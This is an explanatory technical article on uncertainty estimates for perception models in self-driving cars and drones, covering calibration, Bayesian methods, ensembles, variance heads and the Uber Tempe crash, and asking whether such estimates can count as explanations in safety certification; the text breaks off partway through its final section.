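# Uncertainty estimates as explanations for perception models in safety certification

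## What do perception, uncertainty, explanation and certification mean here?

Cars, aircraft and robots that move by themselves, or that warn a human driver or pilot, need information about their surroundings. Many get it from a perception model, a neural network that turns camera, lidar or radar data into statements about the surroundings, such as labelled boxes around objects. (Lidar measures distance with pulses of laser light.) A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose constants, called weights, come from training on example data rather than from a programmer. Its outputs are sometimes wrong, so engineers have developed ways to attach an uncertainty estimate to each output, which is a number or distribution that indicates how far off the output may be.

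Regulators and independent assessors have to judge whether a vehicle with such a network is safe enough to use. They therefore want some explanation of how the network arrives at its outputs, but neural networks provide very little. Some researchers and regulators treat the uncertainty estimate as part of that explanation.

### One frame through a detector

A car's forward camera may film a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across an unlit road at night. Each frame is a grid of pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. In a convolutional network, a common design, the first layers slide small blocks of weights across this grid, multiplying the weights by the pixel values and adding the results. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) note in the Stanford textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that the early blocks come to resemble edge detectors, while later ones look more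 like whole objects.

The last layers turn all this into candidate boxes. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) describes a general scheme in which the detector emits the same large number of candidates for every image. Each candidate consists of four coordinates for the corners of the box, a list of class scores that sum to one, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. On the night-time frame, the detector might emit a few dozen overlapping boxes around the dark figure, some with "pedestrian" as the top class and some with "bicycle", and many more around nothing.

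Most detectors then remove duplicate boxes by keeping the one with the highest confidence and deleting any other that overlaps it by more than a set amount. Some newer detectors skip this step, including the one in *YOLO26* (2026), which outputs unique boxes directly. Next, the software discards every box whose confidence is below a fixed threshold. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) gives 0.3 and 0.5 as common choices in evaluations. Suppose the best box around the pedestrian has a confidence of 0.42. A threshold of 0.3 would let it through to the rest of the car's software, but a threshold of 0.5 would discard both the box and its confidence, leaving the rest of the software with no sign that a pedestrian might be there.

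The surviving boxes go to a tracker, which links boxes from successive frames into one moving object, and then to a planner, which chooses a path. These parts run at different speeds. In an example drone from the textbook by Gammelli and colleagues, detection and tracking run about 30 times a second, the trajectory planner about 10 times and the flight controller about 200 times. The planner uses the most recent boxes and never the image itself. The textbook also describes a shift towards end-to-end models, which map sensor data straight to actions. These models may contain no explicit box to attach an uncertainty estimate to.

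### A real crossing

The example closely resembles a crash on the evening of 18 March 2018, when a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data. The crash differs from the example in that the road had street lighting and the labels in the log came from radar and lidar, not from a camera.

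| Seconds before impact | Label | Sensor | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | radar | none |
| 5.2 | other (unknown object) | lidar | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | lidar | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | lidar | along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and other, alternating | lidar | neighbouring lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | bicycle | lidar | stationary |
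| 2.5 | bicycle | lidar | along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | other | lidar | stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | bicycle | lidar | in the car's path |

The software never classified the object as a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, it dropped the object's tracking history and restarted its prediction, as if the object were new. The design also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The NTSB identified the probable cause as the human operator's failure to monitor the road and the system while distracted by a phone, and listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment as a contributing factor.

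In the software that the NTSB describes, changes between labels only reset the prediction, though anyone who reads the log afterwards can take them as a sign of doubt.

### Confidence, calibration and the softmax score

Engineers have long reported measurements from ordinary sensors with a margin of error. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a report from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the avionics company Daedalean, extends this practice to perception models by treating the network as another noisy sensor. The uncertainty estimate for a bounding box's position might be an interval around each edge, such as six pixels either way. For the label, it might be a probability distribution over pedestrian, bicycle and car.

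Detectors already produce a confidence for each box. This number can be read as the probability that the box is right only if the detector is calibrated, which means that stated confidence matches observed frequency. In an example from Cima and colleagues, roughly 30% of a large number of outputs at 70% confidence should be wrong. Calibration is a property of large groups, and a calibrated score can still be useless. If 80% of a detector's boxes are right and every box has a confidence of 0.8, the detector is perfectly calibrated, but the score cannot separate good boxes from bad ones.

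The arithmetic that produces a network's confidence scores does not ensure that they are calibrated. Most classifiers end in a function called softmax, which turns raw class scores of any size into positive numbers that sum to one, as probabilities do. For example, raw scores of 2 for bicycle, 1 for pedestrian and 0 for car become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling the raw scores to 4, 2 and 0 raises the bicycle score to 0.87. If the network doubled its raw scores on every image, its top answers would stay the same, so it would be right just as often but would report more confidence.

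Training pushes scores towards 1, on hard images as well as easy ones. *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain* (Aravantinos and Schlicht, 2020) traces this to the labels. An annotator marks a figure as a pedestrian, never as 70% pedestrian, so the training target puts all the probability on one class, and training narrows the gap between score and target. The scores can also mislead because they must sum to one. If the only classes are pedestrian, bicycle and car, a model shown a deer on the road still divides all the probability among those three.

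### Two kinds of doubt

Researchers usually divide uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the input itself, such as its blur or the object's distance, and more training data would not remove it. For example, Cima and colleagues show a 12-megapixel photograph in which a helicopter takes up a single pixel. In the pedestrian example, the darkness and a dark coat cause this kind of uncertainty. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) cites work which found that estimates of aleatoric uncertainty in object detection vary with occlusion, distance and image quality.

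Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more or better training data could reduce it. For example, a training set may contain thousands of pedestrians and thousands of people riding bicycles but hardly anyone walking beside a bicycle. Even in bright daylight, the network may then give such a person similar scores for "pedestrian" and "cyclist", or predict the wrong label. Adding a few thousand such images would probably help.

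The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, stress that the split is a modelling convention, not a property of the data. The same variability may count as either kind, depending on the model and the inputs it receives. The Tempe crash illustrates this. The woman becomes visible in the forward camera's recording about 2 seconds before the impact, whereas radar had registered her 5.6 seconds before it. If a model uses only the camera, the darkness causes some uncertainty that no training can remove, but adding radar to the inputs removes much of it. Uncertainty is therefore irreducible only relative to a given set of sensors and a given type of model.

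Gillis and Trappenberg give an example that shows why uncertainty estimates are useful. If a model is 95% confident in a wrong class, its output gives false assurance and may go unquestioned, whereas high uncertainty would let a human step in. For a safety engineer, confident errors, meaning wrong outputs with low uncertainty, are the worst kind.

### What counts as an explanation

EASA's preliminary definition describes explainability in terms of understandable and relevant information "on how an AI/ML application is coming to its results". Cima and colleagues quote this definition but find it somewhat circular. They instead classify explanations by what is being explained, who the explanation is for, and how understandable it is, based on the time and expertise needed to understand it.

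An explanation can cover the whole model, such as why a detector works at night, or a single output, such as why it labelled a particular figure a bicycle. An explanation of one output may not help with the next frame. A design engineer wants explanations that help find and repair faults. An assessor, the person or body that judges whether the evidence meets a rule or standard, wants grounds for approval. A driver or pilot needs something to act on within seconds, while an accident investigator may have months. Cima and colleagues expect all four to use explanations of single outputs, and all but the driver or pilot to use explanations of the whole model. Because these users' time and expertise differ so much, an explanation that is adequate for one can be worthless to another.

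In one sense, a person could completely explain the output of a network with fixed weights by following every multiplication from pixels to bounding box. But there are millions of multiplications, and working through them all would not make it any clearer why the label was "bicycle". Explanation methods give up completeness for something a person can understand, which for images is usually a saliency map. The map shades each part of an image by how much that part affected an output. This can be measured, for example, by covering one small patch at a time and recording how far the score for "pedestrian" drops. One such map revealed that a classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

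Unlike a saliency map, an uncertainty estimate doesn't point to anything in the image. In their paper on explainable AI (XAI), *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) note that uncertainty quantification is often considered closely related to explainability rather than part of it, and that it helps users spot potentially unsafe outputs. After interviewing 15 experts on explainability and certification, they expected even established explanation methods to have a limited impact on certification, which relies on comprehensive and correct information about a system.

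### Certification, and where learned weights fall outside it

Certification is the procedure by which an independent body checks that a product, or the company that makes it, meets the requirements of a standard. Aravantinos and Schlicht argue that safety is a property of an entire car, plane or train, and that a neural network cannot be made safe on its own. Engineers therefore start with a hazard analysis of the whole system, listing the situations in which it could hurt someone and rating the risk of each. From the hazard "the car hits a person who is crossing at night" they derive a safety goal for the whole car, then an architecture that meets the goal, and only then requirements for single components. The detector might be required to find a pedestrian at night within a stated distance, with a stated maximum rate of misses. The faults to guard against are equally specific. For example,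 mistaking a pedestrian for a car is listed separately from mistaking a car for a pedestrian.

All of this holds only within the operational design domain, which is the stated set of conditions, such as roads, weather, speeds or airspace. Uber limited its Tempe tests to mapped routes, speeds of up to 45 mph and weather without heavy rain or snow, but set no limit on lighting. A night-time crossing was therefore inside the domain, although the software had no provision for a pedestrian in the middle of the block. A hazard analysis is meant to find such gaps. The developer then assembles a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An assessor examines the safety case.

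The evidence needed to show that a component is safe depends on how it fails. Hardware fails at random, so engineers can estimate its failure rate by running it for a long time and counting the failures. Conventional software fails systematically, meaning that the same input in the same state gives the same wrong result. Developers should fix such a fault once it is found, so a failure rate makes little sense. Standards instead require a disciplined process in which developers trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it and test until they have exercised every statement or every branch.

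A neural network passes such checks, but passing them reveals nothing about its behaviour. Its code consists of generic multiplications and additions that are much the same in a pedestrian detector as in an aircraft detector, and a single image exercises nearly all of it. The weights determine the behaviour, and an engineer cannot trace the requirement "detect a person who is pushing a bicycle" to any weight or group of weights. The failures also don't fit neatly into either category. Aravantinos and Schlicht point out that a network is software, yet a slight shift of the same pedestrian within the image can change the result, which in practice looks much like a random fault.

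Cima and colleagues argue that a developer can explain a model as a whole by documenting the data, controlling the training and proving statistically that performance carries over to new images. They consider this a stronger explanation than exists for complex human decisions. But this stretches the meaning of "explanation". The evidence gives good grounds to expect correct outputs on average, though Cima and colleagues warn that averages can hide weak performance in some part of the operating conditions. It provides no information about the single frame with the pedestrian and the bicycle.

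An uncertainty estimate does concern that one frame. It is available with the box when the planner has to act, and it stays in the log for the investigator. The open question is whether the estimate can replace part of the missing explanation of how the model arrived at "bicycle", or whether it only marks where an explanation is missing.

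## How do Bayesian methods and ensembles estimate uncertainty?

Training produces one set of weights, but many other sets would fit the training images about as well. If those images contain hardly anyone walking beside a bicycle, two networks can give matching outputs on nearly all of them but different outputs for a person walking a bicycle on a dark road. Bayesian methods and ensembles run several plausible sets of weights on the same frame and use the differences between the outputs to estimate epistemic uncertainty. The methods differ mainly in how they obtain these sets of weights.

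### The posterior and the predictive integral

A Bayesian treatment begins with a prior, p(w), which is a probability distribution over the weights w before training. The likelihood, p(D | w), is the probability of the labels in the training data D if w were the right weights. Bayes' rule combines the two:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The result is the posterior, which gives the plausibility of each set of weights after training. To predict the label y of a new image x, one averages over all possible weights:

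p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

The predictive integral averages the model's scores over all possible sets of weights, counting each set in proportion to its posterior probability. Suppose only two sets were possible, with posterior probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the model scored a figure as a pedestrian at 0.9 with the first set and 0.2 with the second. The averaged score would be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

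Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Laplace Redux* that the usual training loss, including its penalty on large weights, equals the negative logarithm of likelihood times prior. Ordinary training therefore already finds a peak of the posterior, and the same loss gives the posterior's height at any other point, up to a constant factor. That constant, p(D), is hard to compute because it is an integral over every possible set of weights. For a detector with 43 million weights, trying just ten values of each would mean 10 to the power of 43 million combinations.

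Random sampling avoids the grid but is still difficult because the posterior has a great many separate peaks. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that would reach the true posterior if it ran forever, on hundreds of TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. In *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) report that some of the 2021 study's runs needed more than 60 million passes through CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs, and that other researchers still doubt whether the runs explored the whole posterior.

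Practical methods therefore replace the posterior with a simpler distribution, q(w), draw S sets of weights from it and average their predictions:

p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/S) Σ p(y | x, wₛ)

This introduces a sampling error, which shrinks as the number of samples S grows, and an error from q having the wrong shape, which remains no matter how many samples are used.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step, which discourages the network from relying too heavily on any one of them. Normally all units are switched back on after training, but Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed keeping dropout active during prediction. The same image goes through the network T times, with a different random selection of units switched off each time. The mean of the T outputs is the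 prediction, and their spread is the uncertainty estimate. A network that already has dropout layers needs no further training for this method.

Gal and Ghahramani gave dropout a Bayesian justification. They proved that training with dropout and a penalty on large weights minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The two distributions here are q, a distribution over the network's weights, and the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a statistical model that defines a distribution over functions. Under q, each column of a weight matrix randomly takes either its learned values or zeros.

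If the engineer sets a single dropout rate by hand, dropout implies an odd posterior, because it switches off all weights at the same rate. A real posterior would be narrow for weights that the data determine closely and wide for weights that the data hardly affect. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) raise the related objection that any sensible approximation to a posterior has to depend on the training data, and an untuned dropout rate does not. They find it more plausible to regard dropout as an ensemble of networks that share weights. Some versions of dropout learn the rate during training, which meets part of the objection.

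Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii, then used them to predict a value far beyond the training period. With dropout switched off, the prediction was absurd and carried no indication of uncertainty. The prediction was still absurd with dropout on, but it came with a wide band of uncertainty.

Monte Carlo dropout is still in use, partly because it takes little compute. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses it to weight driving errors by uncertainty, so that tests on recorded data better predict how well a model will drive. Replacing dropout with an ensemble raised the correlation from 0.69 to 0.80, but dropout remains more efficient for larger models, according to the paper.

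*Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (Müller, Rögelein and Stache, 2026) compares ordinary dropout, DropBlock and stochastic depth as ways of switching off parts of the detectors Faster R-CNN, YOLOv8x and RT-DETRx. DropBlock removes whole patches of a layer's output, because neighbouring positions in an image carry much the same information and losing one of them changes little. Stochastic depth skips entire blocks of layers. It works only in networks where each block adds a correction to its input, so that a skipped block passes its input on unchanged. With L such blocks, there are 2^L possible sub-networks to sample from.

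To add any of the three to a finished detector, Müller and colleagues had to train the models for a further 12 to 20 rounds with the random layers active. With only minimal extra training, the models tolerated drop rates of only about 1%. DropBlock severely damaged detection in YOLOv8x and RT-DETRx unless it was confined to the last layer of the backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from the image. Müller and colleagues also acknowledge that the Kullback-Leibler divergence between a q made of separate points and a continuous prior is ill-defined. They follow earlier work in replacing it with the ordinary penalty on large weights, so the result is only loosely Bayesian.

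### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed a simpler method. They train several networks of the same design, five by default, each with different random starting weights and a different random ordering of the training images, and average the networks' probabilities for each new image. Each network is trained on the full training set. Older ensemble methods gave each network its own random resample of the data, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. In Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' experiments, resampling made the results worse.

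Deep ensembles require a training loss that is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the expected score is best when the stated probabilities match the true ones. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, is one. An optional step trains the networks on images altered slightly in the direction that most increases the loss, so that their predictions vary more smoothly around the training examples.

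The training loss has many local minima, and networks that start from different random weights settle in different ones. An ensemble therefore compares several trained solutions, unlike Monte Carlo dropout, which perturbs one. Minima of the loss are peaks of the posterior, so ensembles can be interpreted as Bayesian, even though their inventors offered them as an alternative to Bayesian networks. In the notation of Jordahn and colleagues, q assigns probability 1/K to the weights of each of the K networks.

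Under this reading, an ensemble assumes that five points can represent a distribution over millions of dimensions. It counts all five equally, however well each fits the data, and ignores the width of each peak. The members also share training data, labels and design. If the annotators labelled everyone beside a bicycle as a cyclist, all five networks would learn the same mistake and agree on it.

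Jordahn and colleagues tested whether ensembles improve when each member is given the local spread that ordinary ensembles lack. They trained each network 30 times, built ensembles of 2, 5, 10 and 20 members, and added the spread using three different Bayesian methods. The tasks were classifying small photographs, judging the sentiment of sentences and predicting the energy of molecules. The added spread usually helped single networks. Larger ensembles did better without it on nearly every task when the test data resembled the training data. With it, they did slightly better on unfamiliar data but often worse on familiar data. A q closer to the true posterior therefore does not necessarily give better predictions. None of the tasks was object detection, so the result may not hold for a car's camera.

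### Laplace approximations

The Laplace approximation starts from a single trained network and estimates how far its weights could move before the fit to the training data became noticeably worse. The basic idea dates from the 18th century. Close to its minimum, almost any smooth loss looks like a parabola, and a parabola in the loss corresponds to a Gaussian, or bell curve, in the posterior. The method therefore sets

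q(w) = Gaussian with mean ŵ and covariance H⁻¹

where ŵ is the trained weights and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at ŵ. For a single weight, H is just the curvature. If the curvature is 100, the variance is 1/100 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the data fix the weight fairly tightly. If the curvature is 4, the standard deviation is 0.5, and predictions that depend on this weight will vary more.

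The full Hessian is impossible to store for a large network because it has one entry for every pair of weights, or nearly two quadrillion entries for 43 million weights. Engineers either keep a simplified version, such as only the diagonal, or restrict the method to part of the network. The last-layer variant fixes all earlier weights at their trained values and gives only the final layer's weights a distribution. A final layer with 256 inputs and 10 outputs has 2,560 weights, so its Hessian has about 6.6 million entries, which is small enough to store.

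Both versions approximate the posterior around the trained weights as a single Gaussian, so they ignore every other peak. The last-layer variant also treats the features from the earlier layers as exact, so its estimate covers only uncertainty about how to combine them. If the earlier layers never learned to separate a bicycle's wheels from a pedestrian's legs, the estimate does not account for that error.

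The method is attractive because it is convenient. Daxberger and colleagues stress that it works after training, even on a downloaded pretrained network, and they published a software library for it. Users still need access to training data and must choose a prior width, which affects the size of the uncertainty. They often tune this width on held-out data.

### Splitting the total in two

Several sets of scores for the same object allow a calculation that one set does not. It uses entropy, which measures doubt in bits. For a yes-or-no question with score p, the entropy is

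H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This is 1 bit at p = 0.5, where the score favours neither answer, and 0 at p = 0 or p = 1. For an ensemble, the entropy of the average score splits exactly into two parts:

entropy of the mean score = mean entropy of the members + mutual information

Researchers treat the mean entropy of the members' predictions as aleatoric uncertainty, since it is the uncertainty that remains within each network's prediction. They treat the mutual information as epistemic uncertainty, since it measures how much uncertainty about the label would disappear, on average, if we knew which member's weights were correct. When all members give the same score, knowing this would not reduce the uncertainty, so the mutual information is zero.

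Three networks that score the figure on the road as "pedestrian" might give any of these results:

| Scores | Mean score | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

In the first row, the individual entropies are 0.47, 1 and 0.47 bits. Their mean is 0.65, and the remaining 0.35 bits come from disagreement. More training images of people with bicycles might bring these three networks together. In the second row, the networks agree that the image does not settle the matter, so a better camera or an added radar would be the more promising remedy. Both rows have a mean score of 0.5, so a log that kept only the mean would lose the difference. (Whether the two parts deserve their names is disputed.)

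The third row would be the same if the object were a road sign and all three networks were wrong. The formula uses only the networks' scores, so it cannot reveal an error that all the networks share.

Many detectors use a version that gives only the total uncertainty. YOLOv8x and RT-DETRx score each class separately, so the scores need not sum to one. Müller and colleagues average these scores over all passes, compute the entropy for each class, and then take the mean over all classes. The entropy of an averaged score includes both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, although they describe their method as measuring epistemic uncertainty. Taking the mean over classes also makes the values very small. They used the COCO photograph collection, which has 80 classes, so a detector that scores "pedestrian" at 0.5 and every other class at 0 or 1 gets 1/80 of a bit. They found that this entropy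 barely rose when detection collapsed on unfamiliar images such as tattoos, and took that as a hint of overconfidence, but dividing by 80 may account for some of the flatness.

Uncertainty about a position splits in a similar way, with variance in place of entropy. Suppose each network predicts a position for the left edge of the box and a variance for that position. The combined variance, in the formula of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, equals the mean of the predicted variances plus the variance of the predicted positions. If three networks place the edge at pixels 400, 410 and 420, each with a standard deviation of 6 pixels, the mean predicted variance is 36 and the variance of the positions is about 67. The total variance is about 103, mostly from disagreement between the networks, which gives a standard deviation of about 10 pixels.

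### What detection adds

Most of this theory was developed for tasks with one answer per image, but a detector returns a list of boxes that can change in length, order and content from pass to pass. The class score also gives little information about the accuracy of the box. *GroupEnsemble* (Yang, Popović and colleagues, 2026) shows an example in which the position and size of the box are much less certain for a person partly hidden by a truck door than for someone in full view.

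Before the software can compare boxes from different passes, it has to decide which boxes refer to the same object. Yang and colleagues and Müller and colleagues both use a simple clustering procedure for this. Yang and colleagues sort all boxes from all passes by confidence and take them in turn. A box joins an existing cluster if it has the same label and its intersection over union with the cluster is above 0.7. Otherwise it starts a new cluster. Intersection over union is the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together.

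Each cluster then becomes one detection. Its box is the average of the cluster's boxes, weighted by confidence, and their spread around that average gives the uncertainty in position. Its confidence is the highest score in the cluster multiplied by the share of passes that found the object. If three passes out of five find a pedestrian, with a top score of 0.6, the confidence is 0.36. This scaling accounts for the passes that missed the object, which a plain average of the scores would ignore.

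The matching rules affect which disagreements the uncertainty estimate captures. Because a cluster holds only one label, it can't show disagreement about the label. If three passes label the figure "pedestrian" and two label it "bicycle", the output is two weak detections in the same place, and a later confidence threshold may remove both. Large disagreements about position can be lost in a similar way. Two boxes 50 pixels wide and 100 tall, one shifted 10 pixels to the side, have an intersection over union of 0.67. With a threshold of 0.7 they count as two objects, and neither object's position uncertainty includes the shift.

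Yang and colleagues also found that some clusters contained more boxes than there were passes, either because one pass had detected an object twice or because two objects stood close together. Allowing only one box per pass made the overall results slightly worse, so they did not keep that limit. For a group of pedestrians at a crossing, part of the reported spread may therefore come from the distance between two people.

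Müller and colleagues also had to modify the code of both standard frameworks they used, because each normally discards the full list of class scores before returning the boxes.

### Variance heads

A variance head is an extra output that predicts the network's error in a single pass. For each coordinate of a box, the network outputs a position and a variance. Nix and Weigend described the idea in 1994, and it is now common in detectors for vehicles. *Towards Trustworthy and Explainable AI for Perception Models* (Beemelmanns, Sharifi and colleagues, 2026) adds a variance head to a detector that places three-dimensional boxes around objects.

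No annotator labels images with variances, so the network has to learn them from its errors. The Gaussian loss makes this possible. For a coordinate with error e and predicted variance σ², it is, up to a constant,

loss = ½ (e² / σ² + ln σ²)

The first term penalises a large error more heavily when the predicted variance is small. The second penalises a large variance, so the network cannot minimise the loss by predicting a large variance for every input. Suppose the predicted centre of a pedestrian's box is 2 metres off, so e² is 4. A predicted variance of 1 gives a loss of 2.0, a variance of 4 gives 1.19 and a variance of 16 gives 1.51. The loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error. Over many examples, the predicted variance therefore approaches the typical squared error for similar inputs, such as distant or half-hidden pedestrians.

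Angles need a different formula because headings of 359 degrees and 1 degree are almost the same, but a Gaussian on the raw numbers would treat them as far apart. Beemelmanns and colleagues use the von Mises distribution, roughly a bell curve wrapped around a circle, for the heading of each box. Their loss also treats the annotated box as exactly right, so any annotation mistake is counted as the network's error.

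A variance head on its own estimates aleatoric uncertainty. It is neither Bayesian nor an ensemble, because it uses one set of weights and doesn't account for what other weights would have predicted. In *A Comparison of Uncertainty Estimation Approaches in Deep Learning Components*, a survey of methods for vehicles, Arnez, Espinoza and colleagues (2020) warn that the variance may be wrong for inputs noisier than anything in the training data, since the network learned to estimate it from that data. The variance may also be wrong for unfamiliar objects, such as a deer when the training data contained none.

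Combining the methods covers both kinds of uncertainty. When predicting quantities, the ensembles of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues use a variance head in every member, which is where the 36 in the earlier example came from. Monte Carlo dropout benefits even more from a variance head, because the noise term in Gal and Ghahramani's formula for predicting quantities is a constant that depends on settings such as the dropout rate and the amount of training data, so it is the same for a sharp image and a blurred one.

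### Time and memory

The methods differ greatly in how much computing they need:

| Method | Training runs | Networks in memory | Passes per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | 1 | often 5 to 20 |
| Deep ensemble | usually 5 | usually 5 | usually 5 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 1, then a curvature calculation | 1, plus a matrix | 1, plus repeats of the last layer |
| Variance head | 1 | 1 | 1 |

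A camera that delivers 30 frames a second leaves 33 milliseconds to process each one. Gal and Ghahramani expected dropout's multiple passes to take no longer than a single pass, because they are independent and can run in parallel. Müller and colleagues report that the delay grows in proportion to the number of passes. Eight of their nine best configurations used 20 passes, although the number of passes had only a minor effect on the results. Whether extra passes add delay depends on how much spare capacity the chip has.

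Yang and colleagues timed dropout and ensembles on a detector from the DETR family, in which an encoder extracts features from the image and a decoder turns them into boxes. On an NVIDIA A6000 workstation graphics card, one pass through the decoder took 10.7 milliseconds. Five dropout passes run in parallel took 18.4 milliseconds, and five ensemble members run one after another took 53.4 milliseconds. These times exclude the encoder, which ran only once for all methods.

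Sharing the encoder also saved memory. The ensemble had 89 million parameters, compared with 43 million for the single network, whereas five complete copies would have had about 216 million. However, all five members use identical features, so differences between their predictions cannot reflect uncertainty about those features.

Yang and colleagues' own method uses the object queries in a DETR model, which are learned vectors that the decoder starts from. Each query can pick out one object. Some training schemes use five groups of queries to speed up learning and then discard four. Yang and colleagues keep all five and prevent the groups from exchanging information, so one pass yields five separate lists of boxes. This also took 18.4 milliseconds and added 0.7% to the number of parameters. The five lists come from different queries but the same network weights, so their disagreement reflects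 less of the uncertainty than disagreement within a full ensemble does.

Beemelmanns and colleagues ran a detector with a variance head in a research car, using an NVIDIA RTX 4090, a powerful desktop graphics card. It took an average of 24.4 milliseconds per frame and finished 99% of frames within 28.8. They used lidar without the cameras to keep the set-up simple, and reduced the precision of the arithmetic to make the network faster. Five such passes in a row would take about 122 milliseconds, during which a car at 45 mph travels about 2.5 metres. Embedded chips in production cars usually have less power and cooling, so repeated passes would be even harder to complete in time.

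When several components in a chain each produce samples, the sample counts multiply. Arnez, Espinoza and colleagues (2022) simulated a drone that flies through gates in *Towards Dependable Autonomous Systems Based on Bayesian Deep Learning Components*. Its perception network ran 32 times with dropout on each image, which measured only 64 by 64 pixels. Each of the 32 results then went through five control networks, which gave 160 velocity commands to average for every frame.

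Small robots lack the energy and memory to run these methods. *UfM* (Sudhakar, Karaman and Sze, 2026) instead measures disagreement between views, using a network that estimates distance from a single camera. As the robot moves, it sees the same chair from several positions, and a reliable network should place the chair at the same spot each time. The method runs the network once per image, stores earlier predictions as a few hundred three-dimensional Gaussians and treats any shift between views as uncertainty. Paired with a variance head, it needed 3% of the energy and 0.02% of the memory of an ensemble, and it ran at 30 frames a second on a small Arm processor.

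The saving depends on the assumptions that the robot knows its camera's position and that nothing in the scene moves. Sudhakar and colleagues leave moving objects to future work. A pedestrian crossing the road changes position between views even when every distance estimate is correct, so on a street the method would need a way to separate motion from error.

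## Does an uncertainty estimate explain a decision?

Suppose five networks give the figure on the dark road "pedestrian" scores ranging from 0.1 to 0.9, and the car slows down. If a passenger asks why, "the networks disagreed" is a true answer. Provided the planner slows the car whenever the networks disagree, this explains the braking, but not why one network gave a score of 0.1 and another 0.9. Much of the dispute over whether uncertainty estimates are explanations comes from confusing the car's action with the perception model's output.

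### The case for yes

McAllister, Gal and colleagues (2017), in *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, made an early case for uncertainty estimates in self-driving cars. They thought research had neglected safety, interpretability and compliance (with both the passenger's wishes and the law). To improve safety, they wanted every component to pass its uncertainty to the next. In a hypothetical example, an oncoming car is about to turn across the road, but the perception model misses the car's indicator and its position in the turning lane. The next component has no basis for predicting a turn if it receives only the model's top answers. With probabilities, it can calculate the chance of a turn, and the planner can slow the self-driving car in time.

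In their discussion of interpretability, McAllister and colleagues list a heat map of the model's uncertainty as one way to give insight into a decision. They hope such insights will reassure passengers, help engineers check a model against safety standards and help settle liability after a crash. In one of their pictures, a network that estimates distance makes an error at the reflective, transparent window of a red car, and the uncertainty map shows high values in the same place. An engineer who compares the two maps can see where the error is and guess that the glass caused it, but the uncertainty map shows only the location and amount of uncertainty.

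*Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues, 2020) makes the more careful claim that uncertainty complements explainability. Reasons for a model's behaviour may not be enough for people to judge whether the model is wrong or lacks the knowledge for the task, and an uncertainty estimate can help with that. The paper also requires the estimate to be calibrated, because an uncalibrated estimate gives people false information and so cannot make a model transparent.

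In one passage they go further and suggest that a system's uncertainty can help explain an automatic decision afterwards. Decision theory supports this, because it tells a system to choose the action with the lowest expected loss, which is the sum of the losses from each possible outcome, weighted by their probabilities. In their medical example, the loss from missing a cancer is 100 times the loss from a false alarm. If the probability of cancer is p, the system should report cancer whenever 100p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above about 1%. It would therefore report cancer for a patient with a 3% probability of having it, although the model gives a 97% probability that the patient is healthy. To understand that report, a reader needs to know both the 3% and the losses. The same is true of a car that brakes for a bounding box with a "pedestrian" score of 0.05.

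This part of the case is sound for systems in which the planner uses the uncertainty estimate. The estimate is then one of the causes of the action, and an explanation that left it out would be incomplete. But many planners receive a list of boxes that have passed a fixed confidence threshold, and in those systems the confidence explains only why a box is on the list.

### "How sure" and "why"

The opposing view is that uncertainty and explanation are separate subjects. Fresz and colleagues describe this view as common, although EASA lists confidence information under explainability. Falconmore's Oxford doctoral thesis, *On the Role of Explainability and Uncertainty in Ensuring Safety of AI* (2022), develops one set of methods for explanations and another for uncertainty, then combines them.

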